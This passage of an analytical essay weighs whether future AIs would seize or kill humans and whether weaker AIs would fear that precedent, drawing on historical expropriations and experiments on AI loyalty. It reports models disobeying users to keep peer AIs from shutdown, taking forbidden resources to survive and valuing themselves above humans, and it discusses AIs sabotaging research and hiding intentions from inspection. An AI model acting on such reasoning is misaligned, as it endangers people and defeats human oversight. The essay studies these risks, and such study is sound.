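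AIs would face similar choices over the landlord's tenants, his insurers and the pension fund that lends to the bank. A ruling could settle each one, but the strongest AIs would have the most say in it. An AI could lose its savings in a seizure of human property even if everyone agreed that it was an AI.

### Whether the two societies grow together

How many of these cases there are depends on how humans and AIs have been living. Hanson believes that violence is rarer between groups that mix. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* repeats his advice that people should let uploads live and work among them, and that people and uploads should lend and sell to each other through the institutions everyone else uses. He warned against banishing uploads to space, the seas or the attic to avoid shocking people, and against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. A society that followed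 this advice with AIs for fifty years would have many firms that include both humans and AIs, and many interlocking debts between them.

Assadi expects AIs and humans to mix if AIs develop gradually, because they have different strengths. The AIs he was describing could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight or change a light bulb, which almost any person who can solve such problems can do. He infers that AIs will not go straight from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it. The gaps he lists may close quickly, but his argument holds as long as some remain for a while.

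During that time, an AI's interests might depend more on where it worked than on the fact that it was an AI. An AI that designed ships for a Korean yard would want the yard to win orders over its Chinese rivals, whether its colleagues and customers were humans or AIs. Assadi therefore asks why a conflict would be between AIs and humans rather than between two mixed groups. Once humans were obsolete, there might also be conflicts between some AIs and others. He adds that most ways of dividing the world, including most natural ones, never lead to war.

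One defender of Hanson's view compared AIs to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else if they organised. They don't, because they hardly think of themselves as a group and such a war would serve few of their interests. But clever people also have less clever parents, children and friends, and no country forbids them to own a house. AIs will have fewer such ties.

If humans deny AIs rights, AIs that otherwise have nothing in common will share a grievance. Assadi thinks this would make "AIs against humans" the obvious way to choose sides, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

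Denying AIs rights would also largely define the line between humans and AIs. A law that lets humans own things and forbids AIs to has to define an AI. Within a few years, courts would have heard cases about uploads, implants and imitations of the dead. AIs that later wanted to protect only each other could adopt the courts' definitions.

Assadi also expects a sharp divide between humans and AIs if a very powerful AI society suddenly encounters human society. Those AIs would already have their own rules and would owe nothing to human banks or landlords, so excluding humans would disrupt very little.

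Gradual development is probably better for humans, but it may help only for a time. An AI that worked beside humans in 2060 might have no human colleagues or customers by 2100. Humans' main connection to the AIs would then be what they owned, and the C AIs are thinking of cutting that connection. The outcome depends on how mixed the two societies are when AIs become able to kill humans, and decades of earlier cooperation may make little difference.

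### Seeing AIs as "other"

Hanson has complained that people who worry about AI treat AIs as "other" and fear future AIs more than future humans. But he expects people to build AIs that fit human jobs and are subject to legal pressures similar to those on humans. He adds that even without AI, our descendants may have values that would horrify us.

A critic replied that some differences are good reasons for fear. If your neighbour Bob likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably worry about him gaining power. The critic also thought Hanson was too confident that the law would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the force. That confidence seems to me, too, the weaker point in Hanson's case.

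 Being afraid can still make matters worse, if frightened people respond by denying AIs rights or keeping them apart.

Not all humans side with humans over AIs, either. One writer who favours legal autonomy for AIs argued that self-interest gives people little reason to side with all of humanity's descendants instead of with living humans and future AIs, since the AIs will probably be far more powerful. The writer did not think morality was a matter of such calculations. The argument is more worrying when AIs use it, because if power makes a good ally, the C AIs should side with other AIs.

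### A taste for AI prose

Experiments on current AIs can show whether models already favour their own side, and what they treat as their side. A model might favour AIs in general, copies of itself, or just a familiar style of writing. These experiments cannot show what indifferent AIs would do in 2100, because developers train today's models to be helpful to people.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose between a human's description of each item and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, the models chose the AI-written version 89 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 percent for models, 61 percent for humans) and films (70 and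 58 percent), and it disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough, since only 13 people took part and six judged each set.

Laurito and colleagues describe this as a possible bias against humans as a class. But nobody told the models who had written each text. Yu (2025) suggested in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models might favor certain features of style, or that some of the human texts might be less polished. Either way, a woman who paid for an AI to write her advertisement would benefit as much as an AI seller would. The preference therefore doesn't separate humans from AIs, though it could still cost people money.

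The same data are also evidence about loyalty to copies, because each model judged its own descriptions as well as the others'. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed about 22,000 of these choices. After adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was to all five models and how much each model liked AI writing in general, it found that the models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points.

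All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, so they mostly had the same preference. Żatuchin asks readers to bear in mind that he runs a company that measures how AIs describe brands, though his figures come from public data. He also cites experiments in which models favoured related models' work by 3 to 12 points. That could also reflect a preference for style, since related models may write alike.

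### How models treat their copies

A more direct test is to tell a model that it is dealing with itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) did this in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Some models were told that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing "another AI agent". In the first study, this changed contributions by at most 4 points. Models told to care about the group mostly contributed less when playing with a supposed copy, while models told to be selfish mostly contributed more. A model that simply favored its copies would have contributed more in both cases.

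Whether a model cooperates can depend heavily on how the other player behaves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models playing against opponents with fixed strategies. The most cooperative models, which came from Anthropic, always cooperated with a player that always cooperated, but did so far less with one that never did. Some other models cooperated little with any player. An AI that expected to keep the rules but fall behind in ability would hope for other AIs to respond to conduct, as the cooperative models did.

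AIs sometimes attack other AIs. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were running out of energy, and each could share with the other or attack it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the instructions described the situation as a game. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials of each kind.

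*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) gave 11 models a choice between staying within permitted limits and drawing on a forbidden resource that humans needed. Some models behaved well throughout, others exploited the resource, and many behaved worse as supplies ran short. This is evidence about self-preservation, and a model that takes from humans to save itself may be just as willing to take from an AI.

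### Protecting another AI from shutdown

The strongest sign of loyalty between AIs comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told eight leading models about past dealings with another AI, without asking them to protect it. All eight sometimes disobeyed their users to keep the other AI from being shut down. They did so even when they recognised it as uncooperative, but more often when it had been cooperative, at rates as high as 99 percent.

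The effect of past cooperation suggests that the models were partly responding to a particular partner. Their protection of uncooperative AIs looks more like loyalty to AIs as a group, but a general reluctance to see anything destroyed would also produce it. To show that a model is loyal to AIs, an experiment would have to compare how it acts when a human, or something else of value, is in similar danger.

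Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) gives two explanations that don't require the models to be loyal to AIs. The models may have picked up ideas about loyalty and survival from human writing, or they may have extended their training against causing harm to include deleting a working AI. If the second explanation is right, the same training should also make them reluctant to kill humans, and AIs that were indifferent to humans would presumably have lost the effects of that training.

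### Weighing humans against AIs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared how models value humans and AIs by repeatedly making them choose between two possible states of the world. From these choices, they estimated the value a model placed on an amount *N* of a good as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the good. Amounts of two different goods with the same estimated value give an exchange rate between them. On this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

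If the result is genuine, it is clearer evidence of some selfishness than of loyalty to AIs. GPT-4o valued other AIs above some humans but not above humans in general, and it also valued humans very unequally, trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In work they call preliminary, Mazeika and colleagues also found that models moderately preferred outcomes that would spread AIs similar to themselves. That would be loyalty to something like a family, and an AI built very differently could not count on it.

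These rankings may be weak evidence of how models would behave. The comparison between humans and AIs was about years of healthy life, not whom to kill, and the models had to pick an answer. When someone reran the comparison of nationalities with a reworded question, GPT-4o's preferences were much weaker. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that preferences among countries also shift with the setting a model is working in. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94 percent of their other choices, but it also reported a gap between such preferences and what models do.

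*ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cast 12 models as androids in dilemmas inspired by the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Every model chose to save a human over another android at least 94 percent of the time. But seven of the 12 usually refused to shoot an android to get information that would help protect humans. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which never fired, to GPT-4.1 mini, which always did.

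A model that put androids first would have saved the android in the first dilemma. The refusals look more like the common human view that choosing whom to rescue is different from shooting somebody. The game also encourages sympathy for androids. Li and colleagues found that three quarters of the models behaved significantly differently when the same dilemma was presented as a scene from the game instead of as bare text, so their answers might change again outside the game.

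### Arbitrary groups

Models can also favour their own group when the group labels mean nothing. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where giving one more meant giving the other less. When one recipient came from each group, agents tended to favour the member of their own group.

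The agents in this experiment favoured their own group over other AIs, but treated the other group fairly when they heard that it consisted entirely of humans. The favouritism could return if they doubted that the others were human. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans well. An indifferent AI might not follow this norm, and in that case it would still favour whichever group it had been put in.

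That habit may come from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", and many praised the group they were speaking for and disparaged others. If AIs keep this habit, they could favour AIs over humans, but they could also favour their own make of AI over another. Dividing points unfairly is far less serious than killing, but an AI that had watched other AIs take sides over a meaningless label would have less reason to trust them to distinguish only between humans and AIs.

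There is less evidence on whether AIs would all draw the line in the same place. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on focal points, but *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) notes that most experiments on coordination let the agents communicate or learn from earlier rounds. Researchers could ask different models, separately, whether an edited upload or a woman with an implant counts as human, and reward them for giving the same answer. The models might do well, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow larger, probably because they learn from much the same text. But people wrote that text, and they have never had to settle these cases.

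## Whether AIs would fear replacement and have to guess at each other's intentions

Even if every AI drew the line between humans and AIs in the same place, an A AI would still have to consider what will happen to it when it becomes obsolete. Seeing the C AIs kill the humans should worry it only if it expects to become as weak or useless as the humans were and has no better evidence of what stronger AIs intend than what they have already done, and either condition might not hold.

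### The ladder above humans

Humans are at the bottom of Assadi's ladder, below the A, B and C AIs. When Filan interviewed Assadi on the AXRP podcast, he thought the C AIs could follow an obvious rule of keeping everyone who did something useful, however little, and cutting out everyone who did nothing. An A AI with a job would be safe under that rule.

Assadi replied that it would probably not stay there. He compared Filan's rule to the slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which would harm anyone who plans to retire.

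How much this should bother a working A AI depends on how much of its life comes after its last job. A person might work for forty years and draw a pension for twenty, but a program can run for as long as somebody pays for the electricity, so an A AI might work for ten years and live on its savings for a thousand. Nearly everything it wants would then depend on how later AIs treat idle owners. An A AI that spent its wages as they came in would have less to lose, but it couldn't pay to keep running after it lost its job.

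Assadi also wondered whether AIs might want to retire. Filan answered that anyone building an AI would prefer one that didn't, and that people retire mostly because they get worse at their jobs. Assadi mentioned that some start-up founders work very hard for ten years so that they can spend the rest of their lives on a yacht. He didn't want his argument to depend on this, and it doesn't have to, because an AI that would happily work forever still loses its income when a better model takes its job.

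### Whether upgrades would save an older AI

An AI could stay useful by upgrading itself whenever the work got harder. If AIs can do this and humans can't, only humans will become useless, and a working AI has little reason to expect the same fate.

Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade too. Filan thought it would be harder for them because developers can record an AI's training data, look at all its artificial neurons and design it from the start to take improvements, whereas the brain did not evolve for any of this. Assadi brought up uploads, which Filan counts as human and which should share many of an AI's advantages. Filan replied that an upload would still be a copy of a brain that nobody had designed for upgrading. He admitted that AI developers don't seem to be designing for it either, since so far they have mostly made their systems bigger and more confusing.

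An AI might also fear upgrading itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal, and it came to care about bending. It then retrains itself to do better, discovers that casting is more efficient, and comes to care about casting instead. It makes more paperclips than before, but the AI that agreed to the upgrade would have considered this a disaster. Building a separate successor would have carried the same risk.

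Salib describes a similar case on a small scale, in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI earned the most reward by collecting every key. When the researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Some upgrades are less risky than others. Salib thinks that even a large gain in speed might change what an AI wants, because a much faster mind faces different problems. But an AI could surely buy a slightly faster chip without changing what it wants. It could keep up this way for a while, until its competitors pulled ahead through better design. It would then have to either become useless or accept a redesign that might change its goals.

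### Whether the ladder has a top

Filan found it plausible that AIs would keep improving after humans became obsolete, but he could also imagine the improvements eventually running out, when nobody could get more out of each atom of matter. Assadi answered that much of the past century's growth came from changes such as better ways of managing large companies, and that these could continue after basic science was finished. Fashions could also keep changing, though that is a milder threat because an AI that goes out of fashion may come back into fashion.

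If everyone knew which generation of AIs would be the last, fear of displacement could stop protecting the idle long before that generation arrived. The last generation, the Z AIs, will never be displaced, so this fear gives them no reason to spare the idle. The Y AIs, the generation before, can foresee that sparing the X AIs won't change how the Z AIs treat them, so they gain no safety by doing it. The same reasoning then applies to the X AIs, and so on back to the humans.

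This reasoning fails if no generation can tell whether it is the last, because an AI still has a future to protect if it sees a 90 percent chance that a better model will follow it. It also fails if the Z AIs need something from the older ones.

### What a refusal to work would cost

That need would give force to the strike or wage demands that Assadi expects from frightened A AIs, unless the strong AIs could replace them with copies of themselves, as Filan suggested.

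A frightened worker can't charge more than it would cost to have a copy do the same work. Suppose the C AIs pay the A AIs 40 a year, and seizing the humans' property would bring the C AIs another 5 a year. If the A AIs respond to the seizure by demanding 46, the C AIs pay 6 more to gain 5, and would have done better to leave the humans alone. But if copies of the C AIs could do the work for 43, the C AIs would never pay the A AIs more than that. The seizure would then raise their costs by at most 3, so it would be profitable.

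A lot depends on how expensive it is to use a highly capable AI for simple work. Small AIs may stay cheaper for simple jobs, as Assadi expects. Filan agreed that tiny models have their uses, but his understanding was that the biggest available model is often the best choice because it finishes sooner. If the A AIs are much cheaper than any copy, they can ask for a lot before the C AIs replace them.

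The A AIs' other threat was to wreck the machines they run on. Filan doubted that the AI model Claude could destroy itself today, and thought self-destruction was harder for an AI than for a person. Assadi replied that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to learn how, if only for bargaining. But an AI that wants to survive can make this threat convincingly only if it expects to die anyway. It is unlikely to destroy itself over a pay cut, so the C AIs could treat it quite badly without much risk.

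### Whether AIs would build their own successors

Salib argues that AIs would have good reasons not to build better models. He starts from the usual argument for fearing AI, which is that a capable system could have almost any goal, most goals make survival and resources useful, and nobody knows how to make sure that a system has the goal its builder wanted. This argument also applies when the builder is an AI. In another of Salib's examples, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and realises its mistake when the new system starts taking apart the computers it runs on.

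Giving the new AI a copy of its own goal might not help. Developers usually have to reward an AI for what it does itself, because it would learn very little from a reward that came whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip. Salib therefore expects most AIs to have goals about what they themselves do. If an AI that wants to maximise the metal it bends makes an exact copy of itself, the copy will want to bend the metal itself, so the two will compete.

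Salib argues that whether AIs would act on this fear depends on which of three abilities they gain first: improving themselves, seeing the danger in doing so, or making an improved version share their goals. He thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can build AIs beyond the state of the art and nobody knows how to make an AI reliably share a goal. So he predicted that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it.

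AIs may not have much say in whether they help build their replacements. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. This is weak evidence against Salib's argument, because developers also train those models to help, and an AI that was free to refuse might behave differently. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests another way AIs might avoid the fear of replacement. The first AIs able to build a successor might make one only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust, and that successor could then do the same. Each small step is safer, but more steps are needed. If each has a 99 percent chance of preserving the original goals, the chance that the goals survive seventy steps is only about 50 percent.

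An AI that was certain its successor shared its goals might have nothing to fear, and Salib says it might even accept replacement gladly. That certainty would reassure the C AIs about their own D AIs, but it wouldn't help an A AI, because the C AIs had no reason to pass on its goals.

### Sparing humans or stopping progress

An AI that fears its successors could try to set them a good example by sparing humans, or it could stop anyone from building successors. Stopping their construction is more direct, since a successor with strange goals might ignore the example, or might be so strong, like the newcomer in the coalition model, that no rule could restrain it. If C AIs could halt all further progress, they would have no D AIs to fear. They could then kill the humans, as long as they could tolerate alarming the A and B AIs.

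Fear of successors could even give AIs a reason to kill humans. Salib suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might also prevent people from building better ones, by corrupting research data, planting bugs or damaging hardware. A more capable system could endanger them, and they would know that people tend to stop running old models once they have new ones. Salib presents this sabotage as possibly good for humans, since it might keep them from building something that destroyed them. But AIs could also stop the research by killing the researchers. Filan's guess that early AIs would kill humans mainly to stop them from building rivals is based on much the same fear.

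In the case Salib and Assadi discussed, AIs do all the research by 2100, and killing human landlords would not delay the D AIs at all. The AIs would have to restrain one another instead. Salib thinks they might manage this better than people do, partly because only a few of them would be able to build a D AI at first. He accepts that their agreement could break down as their number grew, since one AI in 100 could still build a D AI even if the other 99 held back.

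Fear of successors therefore helps humans most when AIs can't prevent better AIs from arriving but can still influence how those AIs will treat those they make obsolete. This situation is quite possible, and many people would say humans are in it today.

### Looking inside another mind

An A AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to care how stronger AIs treat those they have no use for. But it would not need to study what happened to the humans if it could find out the C AIs' intentions directly. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may seem a lot of hassle, but think it could be well worth it, because many new deals become possible once each side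 can be sure the other will keep them.

If inspection worked perfectly, the A AI would already have read the C AIs' plans for retired AIs, so it would learn nothing new about them from the killing.

An imperfect inspection could still reassure the A AI. In the earlier example, because of the killing, its estimate of the chance that the C AIs would kill anyone weak and useless rose to 37.5 percent. If 95 percent of safe AIs and 10 percent of dangerous ones would pass an inspection, and the C AIs passed, the estimate would fall to about 6 percent. If dangerous AIs had learned to hide their plans well enough to pass 80 percent of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 34 percent.

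Assadi expects inspection to be difficult. He calls neural networks "opaque even to themselves", and thinks they are more like brains than like software whose behaviour can be proved. Sharing all the numbers that make up a network might have some value, but he isn't sure it would give AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. He and Filan agreed that researchers already understand the inner workings of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains. Filan added that training records would help an AI tell whether another AI was like itself. The AIs of 2100 will presumably have much better tools, but the AIs they need to inspect may also be much more complicated.

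An AI could also test a copy of another AI without understanding how that AI worked. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would be very interested in simulating that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. This would catch an ordinary crook but could miss one who cheats only in rare circumstances. A thousand random tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including a situation that comes up once in 10,000. The C AIs might also guess that they were being tested and behave well, whereas they had better reason to think the situation was real when they killed the humans.

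Redesign would replace an unreadable mind with a readable one. But the AI doing it would have to get its own goals into the new mind, and if Salib is right, it may not be able to read those goals. The same problem affects Salib's suggestion that AIs could avoid an arms race by showing each other their code, since he notes that they may find the code hard to understand. Better tools for reading minds would reduce AIs' fear of successors, because they could build ones they trusted, and would also reduce their need to judge other AIs by their past.

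An AI built jointly by two others could turn out badly even if neither had hidden a back door in it. They might train it to prevent theft, and it might instead learn to prevent complaints about theft, because the two would look much the same during training. They might not find out until it stopped someone from complaining about a real theft.

### What the weaker side can see

Assadi points out that less sophisticated parties may be unable to design or properly inspect an AI meant to enforce an agreement. An A AI would presumably have the same trouble inspecting the mind of a much more sophisticated C AI. It could hire a B AI to do the inspection, but then it would have to trust the B AI.

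This matters because Assadi's argument relies on the weaker AIs being alarmed. The C AIs might learn to read each other's intentions very well while the A AIs still have to judge them by their behaviour. His argument requires only that AIs still rely partly on past behaviour to predict what others will do, and the weakest AIs probably rely on it most.

Letting somebody inspect your mind is also risky. A man selling his house would do badly if the buyer could read his mind and learn the lowest price he would accept. An AI that allowed inspection might also reveal how strong it was and where an attacker could get in. If it handed over a complete copy of itself, the other side could experiment on the copy until it found a way to fool the original. Two AIs that didn't know which of them was stronger might each refuse to be inspected first.

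The C AIs would have less to fear from the A AIs, who could do little with what they learned. But the A AIs could sell that information to a rival of the C AIs. A trusted inspector that reported only "safe" or "dangerous" would reduce this risk, if the two sides could find one.

### AIs that do not exist yet

Even a perfect inspection of every C AI would reveal little about the D AIs, which would not have been built yet. The C AIs might sincerely intend to build D AIs that leave pensioners alone, but fail for the reasons Salib gives.

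The C AIs might also change. Assadi expects the values of AIs to drift over time, partly because some kinds will be copied more than others. He adds that an AI's values aren't stored separately from the rest of its mind, so other changes to its mind may alter them too. A C AI that passed an inspection in 2100 might have different values by 2150.

AIs could require every new AI to pass an inspection before anyone switched it on. But older, weaker AIs would then have to find and inspect every newer, stronger one. A jointly built AI could do the inspecting instead, provided it stayed more capable than everything it inspected. If it did so for centuries, it would be close to being a single dominant AI, under which precedents would no longer matter.

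The C AIs' past conduct isn't much of a guide to how the D AIs will behave either, since the D AIs killed nobody. The killing could affect the D AIs mainly through the rules already in force when they arrived. They might join a society where owners had always kept their property after they stopped working, or one where a large group of idle owners had lost everything and the legal system had continued without them.

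Inspection can't fully replace such rules, because what an AI plans to do may depend on what it expects others to do. Reading the minds of people in a bus queue, for example, would show that most of them intend to queue as long as everyone else does. But inspection could help AIs change a rule safely. Before killing the humans, the C AIs could show the A AIs that they all intended to go on protecting AIs, and the AIs might then keep protecting each other. The A AIs would still have to hope that the D AIs did the same.

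## What human history shows about violence against outsiders

AIs that had killed the humans would be trusting later AIs to respect a distinction between AIs and humans that was made before those later AIs existed. People have often relied on similar distinctions between themselves and outsiders. White Americans kept Black people as slaves for more than two centuries, and British settlers drove Aboriginal people off most of Tasmania. Neither group expected anyone to treat them the same way. In each case, we can ask whether the violence later endangered the people who carried it out or allowed it.

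### Slavery beside secure property

In 1860 about 4 million of the 31 million people in the United States were slaves. White Americans still bought farms, made wills and sued each other, and hardly any of them worried about becoming slaves. This makes slavery a good example for the reader who used it to argue that a group needs only force and a marker to identify outsiders in order to rob them.

Slavery may even have made white people safer from one another, as the historian Edmund Morgan argued in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975). In 1676, poor free men, white servants and Black slaves in Virginia joined a rebellion and burned the colony's capital. Over the following decades, planters bought more Africans and fewer English servants. Poor white men gained small privileges over the slaves and had less reason to rebel alongside them, so rich planters had less to fear. If Morgan is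 right, excluding slaves from the rule against violence strengthened that rule among white people.

Slavery also harmed white people. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who hid a runaway risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison. The Civil War killed about 750,000 men, by the historian J. David Hacker's estimate. These soldiers died because white Americans fought each other over slavery, not because slaveholders had started enslaving white people, so their deaths are not an example of violence against outsiders spreading to insiders. AIs could also fight each other over humans, though if none of them cared about humans, they would probably be fighting over land.

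The end of slavery counts against Assadi's view that taking a whole group's property frightens every other owner. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment freed slaves whom their owners had valued at roughly $3 billion, more than the country's railways and factories combined, and almost none of the owners received compensation. Mill owners in Massachusetts did not conclude that they would be next. Freeing slaves is morally the opposite of robbing humans, but it shows that owners can stay calm when others lose a vast amount of legal property, provided they can see why it won't happen to them.

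### How racial lines survived mixed ancestry

Many slaves had white fathers, which might have blurred the line between slave and free. Virginia dealt with this in 1662 by giving every child the status of its mother. Seven of the eight great-grandparents of Thomas Jefferson's children with Sally Hemings were white, but the children were born slaves because their mother was one.

Courts needed another rule when nobody could prove who someone's mother was. In *Hudgins v. Wright* (1806), Virginia's highest court decided that people who looked Black had to prove they were free, while anyone claiming to own a person who looked white or Indian had to prove the claim. In *What Blood Won't Tell* (2008), the historian Ariela Gross describes trials in which juries decided a person's race partly by reputation, including whom the person had mixed with and how neighbours had treated them.

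Legislators also changed who counted as white. In 1785 Virginia defined a white person as someone with less than one quarter African ancestry. In 1924 it changed the definition to someone with no non-white ancestry, but made an exception for people who were one sixteenth American Indian or less, because several leading families claimed to descend from Pocahontas.

Some people were enslaved even though the law should have protected them. In 1845 Louisiana's supreme court freed a slave named Sally Miller after witnesses identified her as the lost daughter of German immigrants. Kidnappers also sold free Black people into slavery. These mistakes and crimes didn't end slavery, because most white people never expected anyone to doubt that they were white. Likewise, cases that are hard to classify, such as edited uploads, might alarm the AIs that resembled them without worrying the rest.

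### The removal of the Cherokees

No white owner had ever seen the slaves as fellow owners. The Cherokees are more like the humans of 2100 than the slaves were, because they held their land under treaties with the United States. They had a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land.

This did not save them. Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In 1832 Georgia gave away Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery while the Cherokees were still living on it. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up all the Cherokees' eastern land for $5 million, against the wishes of their principal chief, John Ross. Soldiers began rounding people up in 1838, after Martin Van Buren had succeeded Andrew Jackson as president. About 16,000 Cherokees had to move to what is now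 Oklahoma, including Ross, even though he was seven-eighths Scottish. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died, though the demographer Russell Thornton thought the number might be twice that.

The lottery winners kept their farms, and the theft of Cherokee land did not make other white farmers fear for theirs. The white people Georgia punished had sided with the Cherokees. In 1831 it imprisoned two missionaries for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, and one of them brought the case that reached the Supreme Court.

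Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even from the government's selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indian tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need much less land and give up the rest. On AXRP Assadi described this as a "semi-coerced sale", with training and ploughs as part of the price. The Cherokees did take up modern farming, but the government took their land anyway. Assadi thinks this made other tribes distrust the government, which made the Indian wars more expensive.

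That is plausible, but Assadi names no tribe that refused an offer because of what happened to the Cherokees. The government went on making treaties with western tribes until 1871. Its expensive war against the Seminoles in Florida began in 1835, before soldiers moved the Cherokees, so the Seminoles can't have been reacting to that removal.

Even if Assadi is right, the transfer was from one group of outsiders to another. The Lakota had good reason to see themselves as being in the same position as the Cherokees. The government promised them the Black Hills in an 1868 treaty, then took the land in 1877. A white farmer in Ohio had no reason to think he would be next. An A AI watching the humans die would have to decide whether it was more like the Lakota or the farmer. If it was like the Lakota, its distrust might do the C AIs some harm but might not protect the A AI, just as the Lakota's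 distrust did not save their land.

### The destruction of Aboriginal society in Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that made sense for those who did it. Britain officially settled the island in 1803. Over the next three decades it gave settlers the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and the settlers filled them with sheep. The governor declared martial law in November 1828, and in late 1830 more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept through the settled districts.

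Nobody knows how many people lived in Tasmania before the British came. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) works backwards from the survivors to estimates of about 3,800 to 12,100, depending on how much disease is assumed. At least 311 Aboriginal people were still alive in January 1831. Settlers had killed about 800 Aboriginal people, and about 200 colonists had died. Disease, hunger and falling birth rates account for most of the other Aboriginal losses, and losing the hunting grounds made all three worse.

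Officials sent most of the survivors to Wybalenna, a mission station on Flinders Island. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart count 161 deaths there from 1832 to 1841, and only seven children who lived to their first birthday.

Assadi gets some of this wrong. On AXRP he tentatively gave the place of exile as Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. He also called the Tasmanians "basically extinct", although he mentioned one population descended from them. Miller writes in *Telling Places in Country* that a sizable number of Tasmanians identify as Aboriginal and live in every region of the state. Most trace their ancestry to small communities on the islands of Bass Strait.

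He also calls the war brief and says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Ryan (2009), in *The long shadow of remembrance*, dates the war from 1823 to 1834. Between 1830 and 1842 the missionary George Augustus Robinson, travelling with a few Aboriginal companions, persuaded most of the remaining people to surrender, so some kind of negotiation was possible.

Since 1835, historians have argued over the killing. In 2002 Keith Windschuttle claimed that massacres were rare and that more settlers than Aboriginal people had died. Ryan finds that many later studies instead suggest settlers used massacre deliberately at particular places and times.

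Colonists died during the war, but afterwards the settlers' land was secure, and they seem to have suffered mainly embarrassment. When a book published in 1870 brought the killings to international attention, a former surveyor general responded with a book that blamed the Aboriginal people for their own deaths. Assadi points out that Aboriginal Tasmanians and Europeans had never shared a system of property. No settler's title depended on a rule that had also protected Aboriginal land, so settlers had little reason to think that taking that land had made their own less safe.

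### Niemöller and the Germans who objected

Martin Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor in Berlin who voted for the Nazis in 1933. Assadi says that Niemöller had no objection to discrimination against Jews and turned against the regime only when it targeted Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller later regretted saying nothing when "they came for" one group after another. Assadi imagines AIs reasoning the same way about humans.

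Assadi leaves out the part of Niemöller's story that best supports his argument. The Nazis arrested Niemöller in July 1937. In March 1938 a court gave him a sentence he had already served while awaiting trial, but the secret police took him straight to a concentration camp, and he remained a prisoner until 1945. An emergency decree of February 1933 let them hold people without a conviction. The Nazis had first used it mainly against communists, and Niemöller had tolerated that.

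However, the Nazis imprisoned Niemöller for resisting their control of the church. Most Protestants who kept quiet never went to a camp. The Nazis had not changed who counted as a Jew, either. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 defined Jews by their grandparents, so nothing Niemöller did could make him one. He was in danger because he opposed the regime, which anyone could do. A cautious A AI might learn from his case not to criticise the C AIs.

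Another German case is closer to the A AI's situation. In 1940 and 1941 Nazi doctors gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients, whom officials regarded as a useless burden. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against this. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home crippled would be in danger too. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, though historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision. Doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs.

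During those same months, Germans were shooting Jews by the tens of thousands in the Soviet Union, and German church leaders made no comparable public protest. The two cases also differed in other ways, since the patients had families nearby and most of the shootings took place far away. But Galen's argument worked on people who were not disabled because they all expected to grow old and could then be at risk themselves. Most of them had no similar reason to see the killing of Jews as a threat to themselves.

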